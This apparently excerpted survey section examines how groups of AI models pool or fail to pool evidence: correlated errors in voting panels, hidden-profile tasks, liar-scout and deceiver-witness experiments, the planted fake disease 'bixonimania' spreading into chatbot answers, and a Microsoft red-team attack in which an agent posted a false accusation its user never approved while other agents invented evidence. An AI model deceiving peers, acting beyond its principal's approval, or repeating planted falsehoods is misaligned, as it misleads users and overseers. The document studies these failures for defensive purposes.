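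The ceiling depends heavily on the answer format. When Chen asked 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options from some of these questions and had models write their own answers. All the models missed the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Luck explains part of the difference. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that they all miss a given question is less than one in a million. A ceiling near 100% on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't show that each question has at least one model that knows the answer. A panel of five AI judges graded the written answers. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but Kohli's results are a reason not to treat this agreement as proof that the grades were right.

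Even when some model in the panel is right, someone has to find out which one. Chen tried four routers, which choose a model to answer each question, on a pool of 15 models. None reliably beat sending every question to the best overall model. One router, GPT-5-mini, had a description of each model's strengths and chose the best overall model every time.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right option.

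Correlated errors largely explain the vote's result. If 15 models with these accuracies had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that when models missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. With only three wrong options, some overlap would occur by chance. In *ADAGE* (2026), a set of questions about proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese, the models did little better than guessing on the Amharic questions, and more than half of their wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option. Such figures are easy to overrate, because if ten models picked at random among three wrong options, the most popular one would already get nearly half of the answers. The 87% for Colombian law is high enough to suggest that the models shared misconceptions.

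Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that no unsupervised vote can recover them. However, the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Their conclusion that voting doesn't help also depends on what the vote is compared with. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 points above their average. Voting would have reduced accuracy for someone who already knew that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model, but would probably have improved it for someone choosing a model blindly.

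All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and false beliefs about the law may not have been the cause. The correct answer to two of them was a "both" or "none of the above" option, which models tend to avoid. One question referred to a resolution whose text the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested point of legal doctrine. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

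### When a panel does help

Panels do much better on mathematical problems. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. A "jury" of four models from different developers then solved the problem once each, without seeing those solutions or each other's work. Software picked one of the 12 solutions that matched the jury's most common answer. Liu compared this method with four verifiers, which are models trained specifically to score solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method picked a correct answer.

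| Way of choosing | MATH-500 (mathematics) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen scores its own solutions | 93.2 | 30.0 | 26.3 |
| Four trained verifiers | 92.8–95.6 | 33.3–56.7 | 26.8–32.3 |
| Jury | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| A perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

The jury matched or beat every verifier, though its lead over the best one on MATH-500 and GPQA could be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 20 percentage points on it equal six problems.

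Models that get a mathematical problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers, as copies of one model do when they vote. On MATH-500, all four models gave the same wrong answer to only 0.4% of the problems. They agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, their unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time. Liu found that the shared errors on GPQA came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

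The results outside mathematics should be treated with some caution. The jury's vote was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while the models in Chen's study averaged 66% on multiple-choice questions from the same set. Something in the procedure, such as answers being cut short, may have lowered the jury's score. On MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, all the jury's models gave the same wrong answer 14% of the time. Shared misconceptions or a fault in reading the answers seem more likely explanations than Liu's, which is that the test's ten options make models choose the same wrong answer. Extra options should make it rarer for models to match by accident.

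Panels also work better when their members are about equally good, because weak members can outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the strong model alone. With three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. Liu acknowledges that a jury of very unequal models doesn't beat its best member. The comparisons in the table don't test this, because they compare the jury with other ways of choosing among Qwen's solutions.

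Chen's results show the same effect. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. When Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. By the formula above, three answers from different models are worth 1.6 votes, and three from the same model are worth 1.2.

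In a larger example, the forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, on a scale where 0 is a tie and negative scores mean the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from a tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The contest doesn't show how much of the decline came from weak bots and how much from errors the bots shared.

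### Choosing models that fail differently

Picking models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the original nine were worth. Liu found that replacing one model asked repeatedly with different models from the same family made a larger difference (0.68 to 0.52) than then using models from different families (0.52 to 0.47).

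Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. They consider two models that check the same claims, and ask how often both accept a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

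Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both models improve so that each accepts only 15% of false claims, the share falls further, to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 downloadable models by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When choosing a second model as a checker, its accuracy therefore usually matters more than who made it.

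Choosing a panel's models by a better measure of difference than who made them might help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares models by compressing their writing. Two texts compress into a smaller file when they share patterns, so the file's size indicates how similar they are. This method needs no answer key. Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts, corrected for length and the mix of characters, and used the results to pick the 200 most varied of the roughly 500,000 possible panels of five. They tested these panels on ten unrelated sets of questions, with an answer needing at least three of the five votes. The varied panels did modestly better than equally capable panels, giving 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with 12.7, and 72.4 right answers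 compared with 71.6. Choosing panels by differences in the meaning of their replies removed fewer errors.

Where past answers are available, software can learn how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with 15 models and yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets. He trained the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 questions settled only after every model's training data ended. He measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50%. The best learned weighting scored 0.241, better than any single model.

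Douven argues that the weighting succeeded by exploiting differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and hardly at all with its accuracy, but with only 15 models, that correlation could be due to chance. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is caution. A formula based only on the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, nearly as well as the full set of weights. That formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the large penalties for confident mistakes. Human traders still did much better. On an earlier set of 208 questions, Manifold's market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132, while the average of the models scored 0.266.

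### Why different models share errors

The most common explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same web text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four families misdescribed the world's writing systems in the same direction, and attributes this to their shared web text. That is plausible, but the models also share a basic design and similar training methods, which could explain the result too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and lists shared text, design and training methods as possible causes. Those figures are not comparable with Kohli's. If three models gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would correlate perfectly under this measure, because each error would depend only on the outcome. Tieman and Markou suspect another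 cause, that some developers train their models on the output of other models.

Ability also seems to affect how often models make the same mistakes. Chen reports that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes on which they used to differ, so their remaining errors fall on the same hard or badly worded questions. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than like Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but this doesn't show that Opus and Gemini shared errors, because two strong models will often agree simply because both are right.

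Some shared errors have nothing to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for multiple-choice questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and little of it remained without one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preferences can't explain Kohli's main result, because those judges answered in words, and reversing the order of the labels in their instructions barely changed the number of effective votes. But Kohli's judges did have a bias toward the label "contradiction". When all nine were wrong, it made up about half of their wrong labels, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the pairs. Asking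 the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the number of effective votes fell to 1.94.

Errors overlap much less in some kinds of work. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of the 150 passages where at least one model made a major error, 132 had such an error from only one model, and none had one from all four. But the study judged only translations that differed strongly from the reference versions, so other models may have made subtler mistakes in the same passages.

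## Groups in which one member holds the decisive evidence

The panels in the previous section gave every model the same question and facts. In many working groups, members know different things because one agent reads the contracts, another the sensor logs and a third the customers' emails. An agent with a decisive fact has to mention it, and the others have to believe it without being able to confirm it. But a liar can easily mislead a group that readily believes a single member. Anthropic tested models on both problems in the August 2026 study that also described 18 agents picking the same branch name.

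### How shared facts mislead a group

Psychologists study the first problem with a task called a hidden profile. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and only one member knows each of the facts that would reverse the choice. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job applicants, Ana and Ben, and every fact counts equally.

| Who knows it | In Ana's favour | In Ben's favour |
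|---|---|---|
| All four agents | Speaks the clients' language | Ten years' experience; has led a team; interviewed well |
| Only agent 1 | Won her last firm's largest contract | |
| Only agent 2 | Has excellent references | |
| Only agent 3 | Already knows the firm's software | |
| Only agent 4 | Trained two colleagues who now run departments | |

Ana has five points in her favor and Ben has three. But each of the four agents knows only two of Ana's points and all three of Ben's, so they all start out preferring Ben. If they voted without discussion, they would unanimously make the wrong choice, and adding voters with the same kind of partial information wouldn't help.

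An ordinary discussion may not help much either. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A shared fact then comes up 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), because any of the four agents can mention it, but a private fact comes up only 50% of the time. A majority will prefer Ana only if at least three of the four private facts come up, which happens in 31% of discussions.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed this explanation and added that people mostly mention facts supporting the option they already prefer. They asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of his eight good points,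 18% of 38 groups did, even though the students knew that the others might have different information. In one version, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, in which groups with the facts divided among their members were eight times less likely to make the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact.

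### Agents that keep their facts to themselves

Anthropic gave hidden profiles to groups of four agents, who discussed and then voted on two options in matters such as hiring, investment and buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. Four agents voting at random would score 31%, since a two-two tie isn't a majority, so most of these other groups did about as well as chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

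A group can fail to use one member's decisive evidence because that member never mentions it or because the others give it too little weight. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Across 15 models and 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67%. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent share all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

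So these agents could use the facts once they had them, and they failed mainly because they didn't mention them. The size of the gain is less certain, because 4% is an oddly low starting point when GPT-4.1 groups scored about 34% on the full set of tasks. Still, 93% is far above either figure.

Agents may not share a decisive fact because it doesn't always look decisive on its own. In one of the tasks, a group has to choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they show that it will flood.

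Asking agents to share everything they knew helped less than forcing them to. On three tasks, asking raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 47%, compared with 73% for an agent given all the facts. Instructing one agent to argue against the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%.

A fixed agenda worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Li and colleagues tested three models this way. On the 18 tasks, groups of these models were right 73% to 80% of the time, even though nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

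In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) use software to moderate a discussion among AI agents. After every message, each agent reports how probable it considers each option. When the discussion becomes repetitive, the software can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. When the agents disagree, it can prompt the one whose estimates are furthest from the average to explain its evidence. They report higher accuracy than with fixed turns or free discussion, across 12 models. The method can take a lot of computation, because the software may try out every possible intervention before choosing one.

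Some models also misjudge facts they can already see. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a list of facts with labels showing which agents held each one. The models gave more weight to facts held by many agents, although the experimenters had assigned the facts, so the number of holders was not evidence of anything. Removing or shuffling the labels raised accuracy on hidden profiles by 13 to 24 percentage points.

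A fact that only one member knows is worth hearing, but its rarity is not a reason to give it the most weight. When Imel and colleagues had to shorten the list, Qwen2.5-7B reached an accuracy of 64.0% with the rarest facts kept and 64.5% with random ones kept. Both figures are averages over tasks in which the private facts pointed to the right option and tasks in which they pointed to the wrong one.

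### Finding the scout that lies

Anthropic's other test concerns false reports. A listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two roads to take. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable, so it has to notice that some reports conflict and work out which scout is lying.

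Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 60 for the north road and the liar reports 20. A listener that averages the three reports gets 47 and wrongly takes the south road. A listener that notices two scouts contradicting the third can ignore the third scout's report, and can also ignore its later reports, including on roads where it may be the only scout reporting. If only one honest scout and the liar had reported on the north road, the listener would have known that one of them was wrong but not which.

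Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules based on these strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all reports, and "learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted the liar. In the road task, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the result of a listener that knew from the start who the liar was.

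Anthropic thinks the problem is disposition rather than knowledge, since every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't always evidence. The test fits that view because it didn't prompt the listener to be suspicious. It was also fairly easy, because three honest scouts outnumbered one liar. If two scouts had lied together, the rule of dropping anyone contradicted by two others could have removed an honest scout.

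### Can one setting for trust solve both problems?

Anthropic argues that the two failures are opposites in one respect. The listener trusts a bad source, while the group with a hidden profile gives one member too little weight. Making agents more sceptical in general would help the listener and hurt the group, and making them more trusting would do the reverse.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first used for tasks such as reading radar screens, makes the argument precise by separating two things that both affect how often an agent gives way. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, apply it to models under pressure to change an answer. Let *H* be the share of correct challenges that an agent accepts and *F* the share of incorrect ones. Then

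*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The number *d′* measures how well the agent tells good challenges from bad ones, and *c* measures its general reluctance to give way. For example:

- An agent that accepts 84% of correct challenges and 50% of incorrect ones has a *d′* of 1 and a *c* of −0.5.
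- If it becomes more sceptical without becoming more discerning, it might accept 50% and 16%. Its *d′* is still 1, but *c* is now +0.5.
- An agent that accepts 84% and 16% has a *d′* of 2.

Basta and colleagues used simulated users to challenge seven models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. They then told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact held up when they reconsidered it. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to wrong users who claimed expertise 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of corrections from users who were right, instead of 99%. GPT-6 Luna likewise resisted both kinds of user more and got no better at telling them apart. Each test involved one model and one user rather than a group, but the results are what Anthropic's argument predicts.

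Anthropic's own results show that a model can still do well on both tests, since Mythos 5 led on both. If models differed only in how trusting they were, the best at catching the liar should have been among the worst at hidden profiles. In Basta and colleagues' terms, Mythos 5 probably has a higher *d′*. They also found that *d′* differs between models. The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. A better model can therefore reduce both errors, even if an instruction to be careful mostly reduces one by increasing the other.

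The two tests also conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues' results suggest that many groups fail hidden profiles because nobody mentions the decisive facts, and more trust wouldn't help with unmentioned facts. A private fact in a hidden profile also usually adds to what the others know rather than contradicting it. For example, Ana's references can be excellent even though Ben has ten years' experience. An agent that accepted new facts but investigated conflicting ones could do well on both tests without becoming more or less trusting overall.

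People similarly make trust depend on circumstances. Anthropic points to courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and to markets, where dishonest traders lose their reputations, though most agents have no reputation to lose.

Agents may ignore a record of one another's past answers, so providing one isn't enough. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples that showed five past rounds, in which one colleague was always right and another always wrong, followed by a new question with both colleagues' answers. They then tested the models on examples where the colleague with the perfect record got the new question wrong and the other got it right. A model that relied on the record would have done much worse on these, but when Qwen2.5-3B could read its colleagues' reasoning, its accuracy on mathematical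 problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. It had apparently learned to judge the answers themselves and paid little attention to who gave them.

In Zhou and colleagues' remedy, the model first sees only the record and writes a short assessment of each colleague. It then answers the new question using the assessment, without seeing the record. On programming problems where colleagues gave answers without reasoning, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 50% to 76% with no training. However, relying on past answers would also help a colleague that earned trust before lying.

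### One deceiver among five witnesses

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a member with crucial evidence lie to a group that needed to pool what it knew. They adapted 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents knows only what one character saw, and together they have to work out where the object ended up. The agents can also answer "unknown".

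In one story, a turnip starts in a pantry. Amelia moves it to a box, Hannah moves it to a bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Nobody sees all three moves. Hannah and Lucas both see the last one. Mason sees Hannah's move but not Lucas's, so he can truthfully report that he last saw the turnip in the bottle.

The researchers ran each story once with honest agents and once with a deceiver in Hannah's position. In this story, the deceiver invents a further move that puts the turnip back in the bottle. In others, the deceiver gives a false time for an old sighting or message. The agents read one another's testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted privately. The table combines results from teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. It counts only the votes of the four agents who were not in Hannah's position, and at least three of them had to agree for a majority.

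| Final vote | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Being good at pooling honest evidence did not protect teams from a deceiver. Grok 4.5 teams did best when every member was honest and worst when the team included a deceiver; their performance fell by 79 percentage points.

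Most of the damage occurred as soon as the agents read the testimony, and discussion then reinforced whichever answer was ahead. Three rounds of discussion raised the share of majorities for the true location by 11 points in honest groups and the share for the false location by 16 points in deceived groups. Lucas's agent testified truthfully in both kinds of group. The other agents cited its testimony about as often as the deceiver's but sided with the deceiver's far more often (70.7% against 25.4%).

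The false testimony also spread further. Of the agents that cited only the true testimony in the first round, 83% were citing the false one by the second. Only 38% of those that started with the false testimony took up the true one.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the deceiver had to keep arguing by removing it from GPT-5.5 teams before the discussion. When it left without saying anything useful, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories. When it left one false testimony behind, they found it in only 37. Teams whose deceiver stayed did only slightly worse, with 31. By the last round, the honest agents were sustaining the lie themselves, citing the absent deceiver's testimony 273 times and siding with it 197 times.

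### Outside observers and first-hand evidence

Yan and colleagues added three observers who had witnessed nothing and knew only the public record. When the observers read the discussion without taking part, a majority of them chose the truth in 32 stories, about the same as the participants' 31, but a majority chose the false location in only 18, compared with the participants' 51. When the observers joined in, majorities for the false location across the whole group fell by 90%, but majorities for the truth fell too. The observers made the group more doubtful but no better at telling which witness to believe. Basta and colleagues' instruction had a similar effect on GPT-6 Luna.

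However, doubt was the correct response for the observers. Yan and colleagues designed the stories so that, once someone lies, the evidence fits two accounts. Either Hannah is lying and the turnip is in the pantry, or Lucas is lying and it is in the bottle. Lucas knows he is telling the truth, but the other honest agents cannot tell which of the two is lying. Correct majorities therefore fell from 72.5% to 14.2% partly because most of the group could no longer work out the answer.

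The 43.3% of groups that settled on the false location failed more clearly, because their members should have answered "unknown". Honest reports probably made the lie more convincing, since every story included one or two witnesses who, like Mason, had last seen the object where the deceiver said it was.

Yan and colleagues propose that systems should separate first-hand evidence from claims that agents relay, and check where each claim came from and whether its sources are independent, so that groups don't count one testimony several times. But many agents in the experiment followed the deceiver even though they already had labels of this kind. The shared record separated the moves a witness had seen from the messages the witness had received, and the instructions explained that a received message didn't establish that a move had happened.

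Labels also can't settle a dispute between two eyewitnesses. Hannah saw the last move, so her lie and Lucas's true report would both be labeled first-hand. To choose between them, the group would need another witness, a record of how reliable each had been, or a way to look in the pantry.

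## An invented disease and other planted falsehoods

The deceiver in Yan and colleagues' stories was one of the five witnesses. An outsider can also mislead a group by planting a claim where its members will read it. In 2024 a medical researcher in Sweden did this with bixonimania, an eye disease she had made up. Several major chatbots and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal later described it as real.

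### Planting the disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, of the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how language models work. She says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few students understood where the models' data came from. She wanted an example they could trace from a loose mention of a condition to a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers.

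She chose signs of reliability that she expected the systems to favour. She invented a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and a named researcher, because named researchers carry more weight than companies. She also put the word "bixonimania" in several places to make it seem credible. Her team wrote two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. The preprints describe bixonimania as a pink discoloration of the eyelids linked to blue light, and the first gives its frequency as about one person in 90,000.

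| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that mentions the disease |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
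| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Anyone who read the preprints could have seen that they were fake. The results section of the first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), contains the words "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The paper also thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

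Readers need a little more knowledge to spot other clues. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The second paper sorts its patients into skin types such as Q and Z, but the scale it cites has only six types, numbered I to VI. Doctors use names ending in "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, but the invented disease affects the eyelids.

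### What the chatbots told people

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several answers that *Nature* had collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, lists Perplexity among the chatbots that repeated the claim.

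Osmanovic Thunström's account is milder than some of the coverage. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the ordinary explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, claims in its headline that ChatGPT gave the diagnosis to thousands of people. In her interview, Osmanovic Thunström describes only her own conversations with chatbots and gives no such number. She also doesn't report how often the chatbots got it wrong, so the experiment shows that a planted disease can reach a chatbot's answers but not how likely this is.

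Osmanovic Thunström expected human reviewers and filters to keep the preprints out of the finished models, and was surprised when even the blog posts got through. She attributes this mainly to Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use to train models. The dates suggest another route for the earliest answers. Training and releasing a model usually takes months, but the chatbots were describing bixonimania within about six weeks of the first blog post. They had probably found the pages through live web search, which would have put the text straight into the model's context. She mentions web search as a weakness too.

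Search is especially unreliable for invented words. A search for "bixonimania" in April 2024 could find only what her team had written, whereas a false claim about conjunctivitis would appear among thousands of accurate pages.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

Human authors also repeated the claim. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. In their discussion section, they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, link it to blue light, and cite the second preprint.

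The claim about bixonimania fitted the paper's own findings. Patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours. The sentence about bixonimania comes soon after a passage on screens and tired eyes. A disease caused by blue light would have helped explain the result, so the researchers had less reason to question the claim.

How the preprint got into their reference list is unclear. Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that scientists had not read the paper, while NDTV suggests that researchers were relying on references generated by AI. One or both explanations could be true. If an AI tool did suggest the reference, the claim passed from people to the tool and back to people, and the authors would have taken the tool's suggestion as a finding from the literature.

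Osmanovic Thunström says the citation then strengthened the chatbots' answers because a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned the disease. This is plausible, but she does not compare answers from before and after the citation.

Although the falsehood was easy to check, the preprint server took 23 months to withdraw the second paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". According to NDTV, the chatbots began to change their answers once Osmanovic Thunström had publicised the experiment. This is weak evidence that they became better at spotting fakes, because a search for bixonimania now finds articles about the hoax, and a chatbot that repeats whatever it finds would also get this right. A better test would use a new invented disease that nobody has exposed.

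### Counting one source several times

Repetition can make a weak claim look strong, and a short calculation shows by how much. It uses odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose a reader gives a newly named disease odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. The reader then sees a report that is four times as likely to appear if the disease is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds by four. If further reports are independent, each multiplies them by four again:

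- One report: 4 to 20, or 17%
- Two reports: 16 to 20, or 44%
- Three reports: 64 to 20, or 76%

But if the second and third reports only copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the disease was real, so the reader's estimate should stay at 17%. A reader who mistakes them for independent reports ends up at 76% on the evidence of a single source.

All five documents (the two blog posts, the two preprints and the *Cureus* paper) go back to one team. Treating them as five independent reports would raise the odds to 1,024 to 20, or 98%. The preprints also gave the disease a false history. Between them they cite six works with bixonimania in the title or the author's name, including a case study, a set of guidelines from an "International Task Force" and advice on managing the disease. Several are dated before the team had used the word in public. A reader who only skimmed the references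 would have thought the field was established.

Many real citations are weaker evidence than an independent report but stronger than a copy. Suppose the researchers writing a later paper would always cite a real disease but would notice and leave out half of all fake ones. Their citation is then twice as likely if the disease is real, so it should raise the odds that the disease is real from 4:20 to 8:20, a probability of 29%. The value of a citation therefore depends on how carefully the citing researchers checked, which readers usually can't see. Banchhor and colleagues evidently did not check carefully enough to notice the Sideshow Bob Foundation, so their citation was little better evidence than a copy.

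Double-counting explains how belief in bixonimania could grow, but not why anyone believed the first report. A paper that calls itself made up is far more likely to exist if the disease is fake. Reading it should have pushed the odds that the disease was real well below 1 to 20, and copies of it should not have raised them. Believing the first report was a failure of reading, and counting its copies as new evidence was a separate mistake. If a more careful hoaxer left out the jokes, readers could protect themselves only by not double-counting.

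### A false accusation among more than 100 agents

Bixonimania spread through web pages that chatbots and doctors read separately. When agents can also talk to one another and vote on what they read, a false claim can gain support much faster. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes test attacks on a live internal platform with over 100 agents. The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, and each acted for a person. They posted in a shared forum, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. The votes determined each agent's reputation, and a low score restricted its access to some tools. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

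In one test, an attacker got a trusted agent to post a false accusation against another agent. The trusted agent's user had neither written nor approved the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". The voting system was supposed to discourage bad behaviour, but an agent that correctly called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

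The comments appeared to show overwhelming support, but none of the agents who wrote them had observed any wrongdoing. Something similar happened in the AI Village's video game, where agents voted to remove GPT-5 because DeepSeek-V3.2 had claimed to see a word in its code. The attacker on Microsoft's platform only had to start the pile-on, and in the AI Village agents started one without any outsider.

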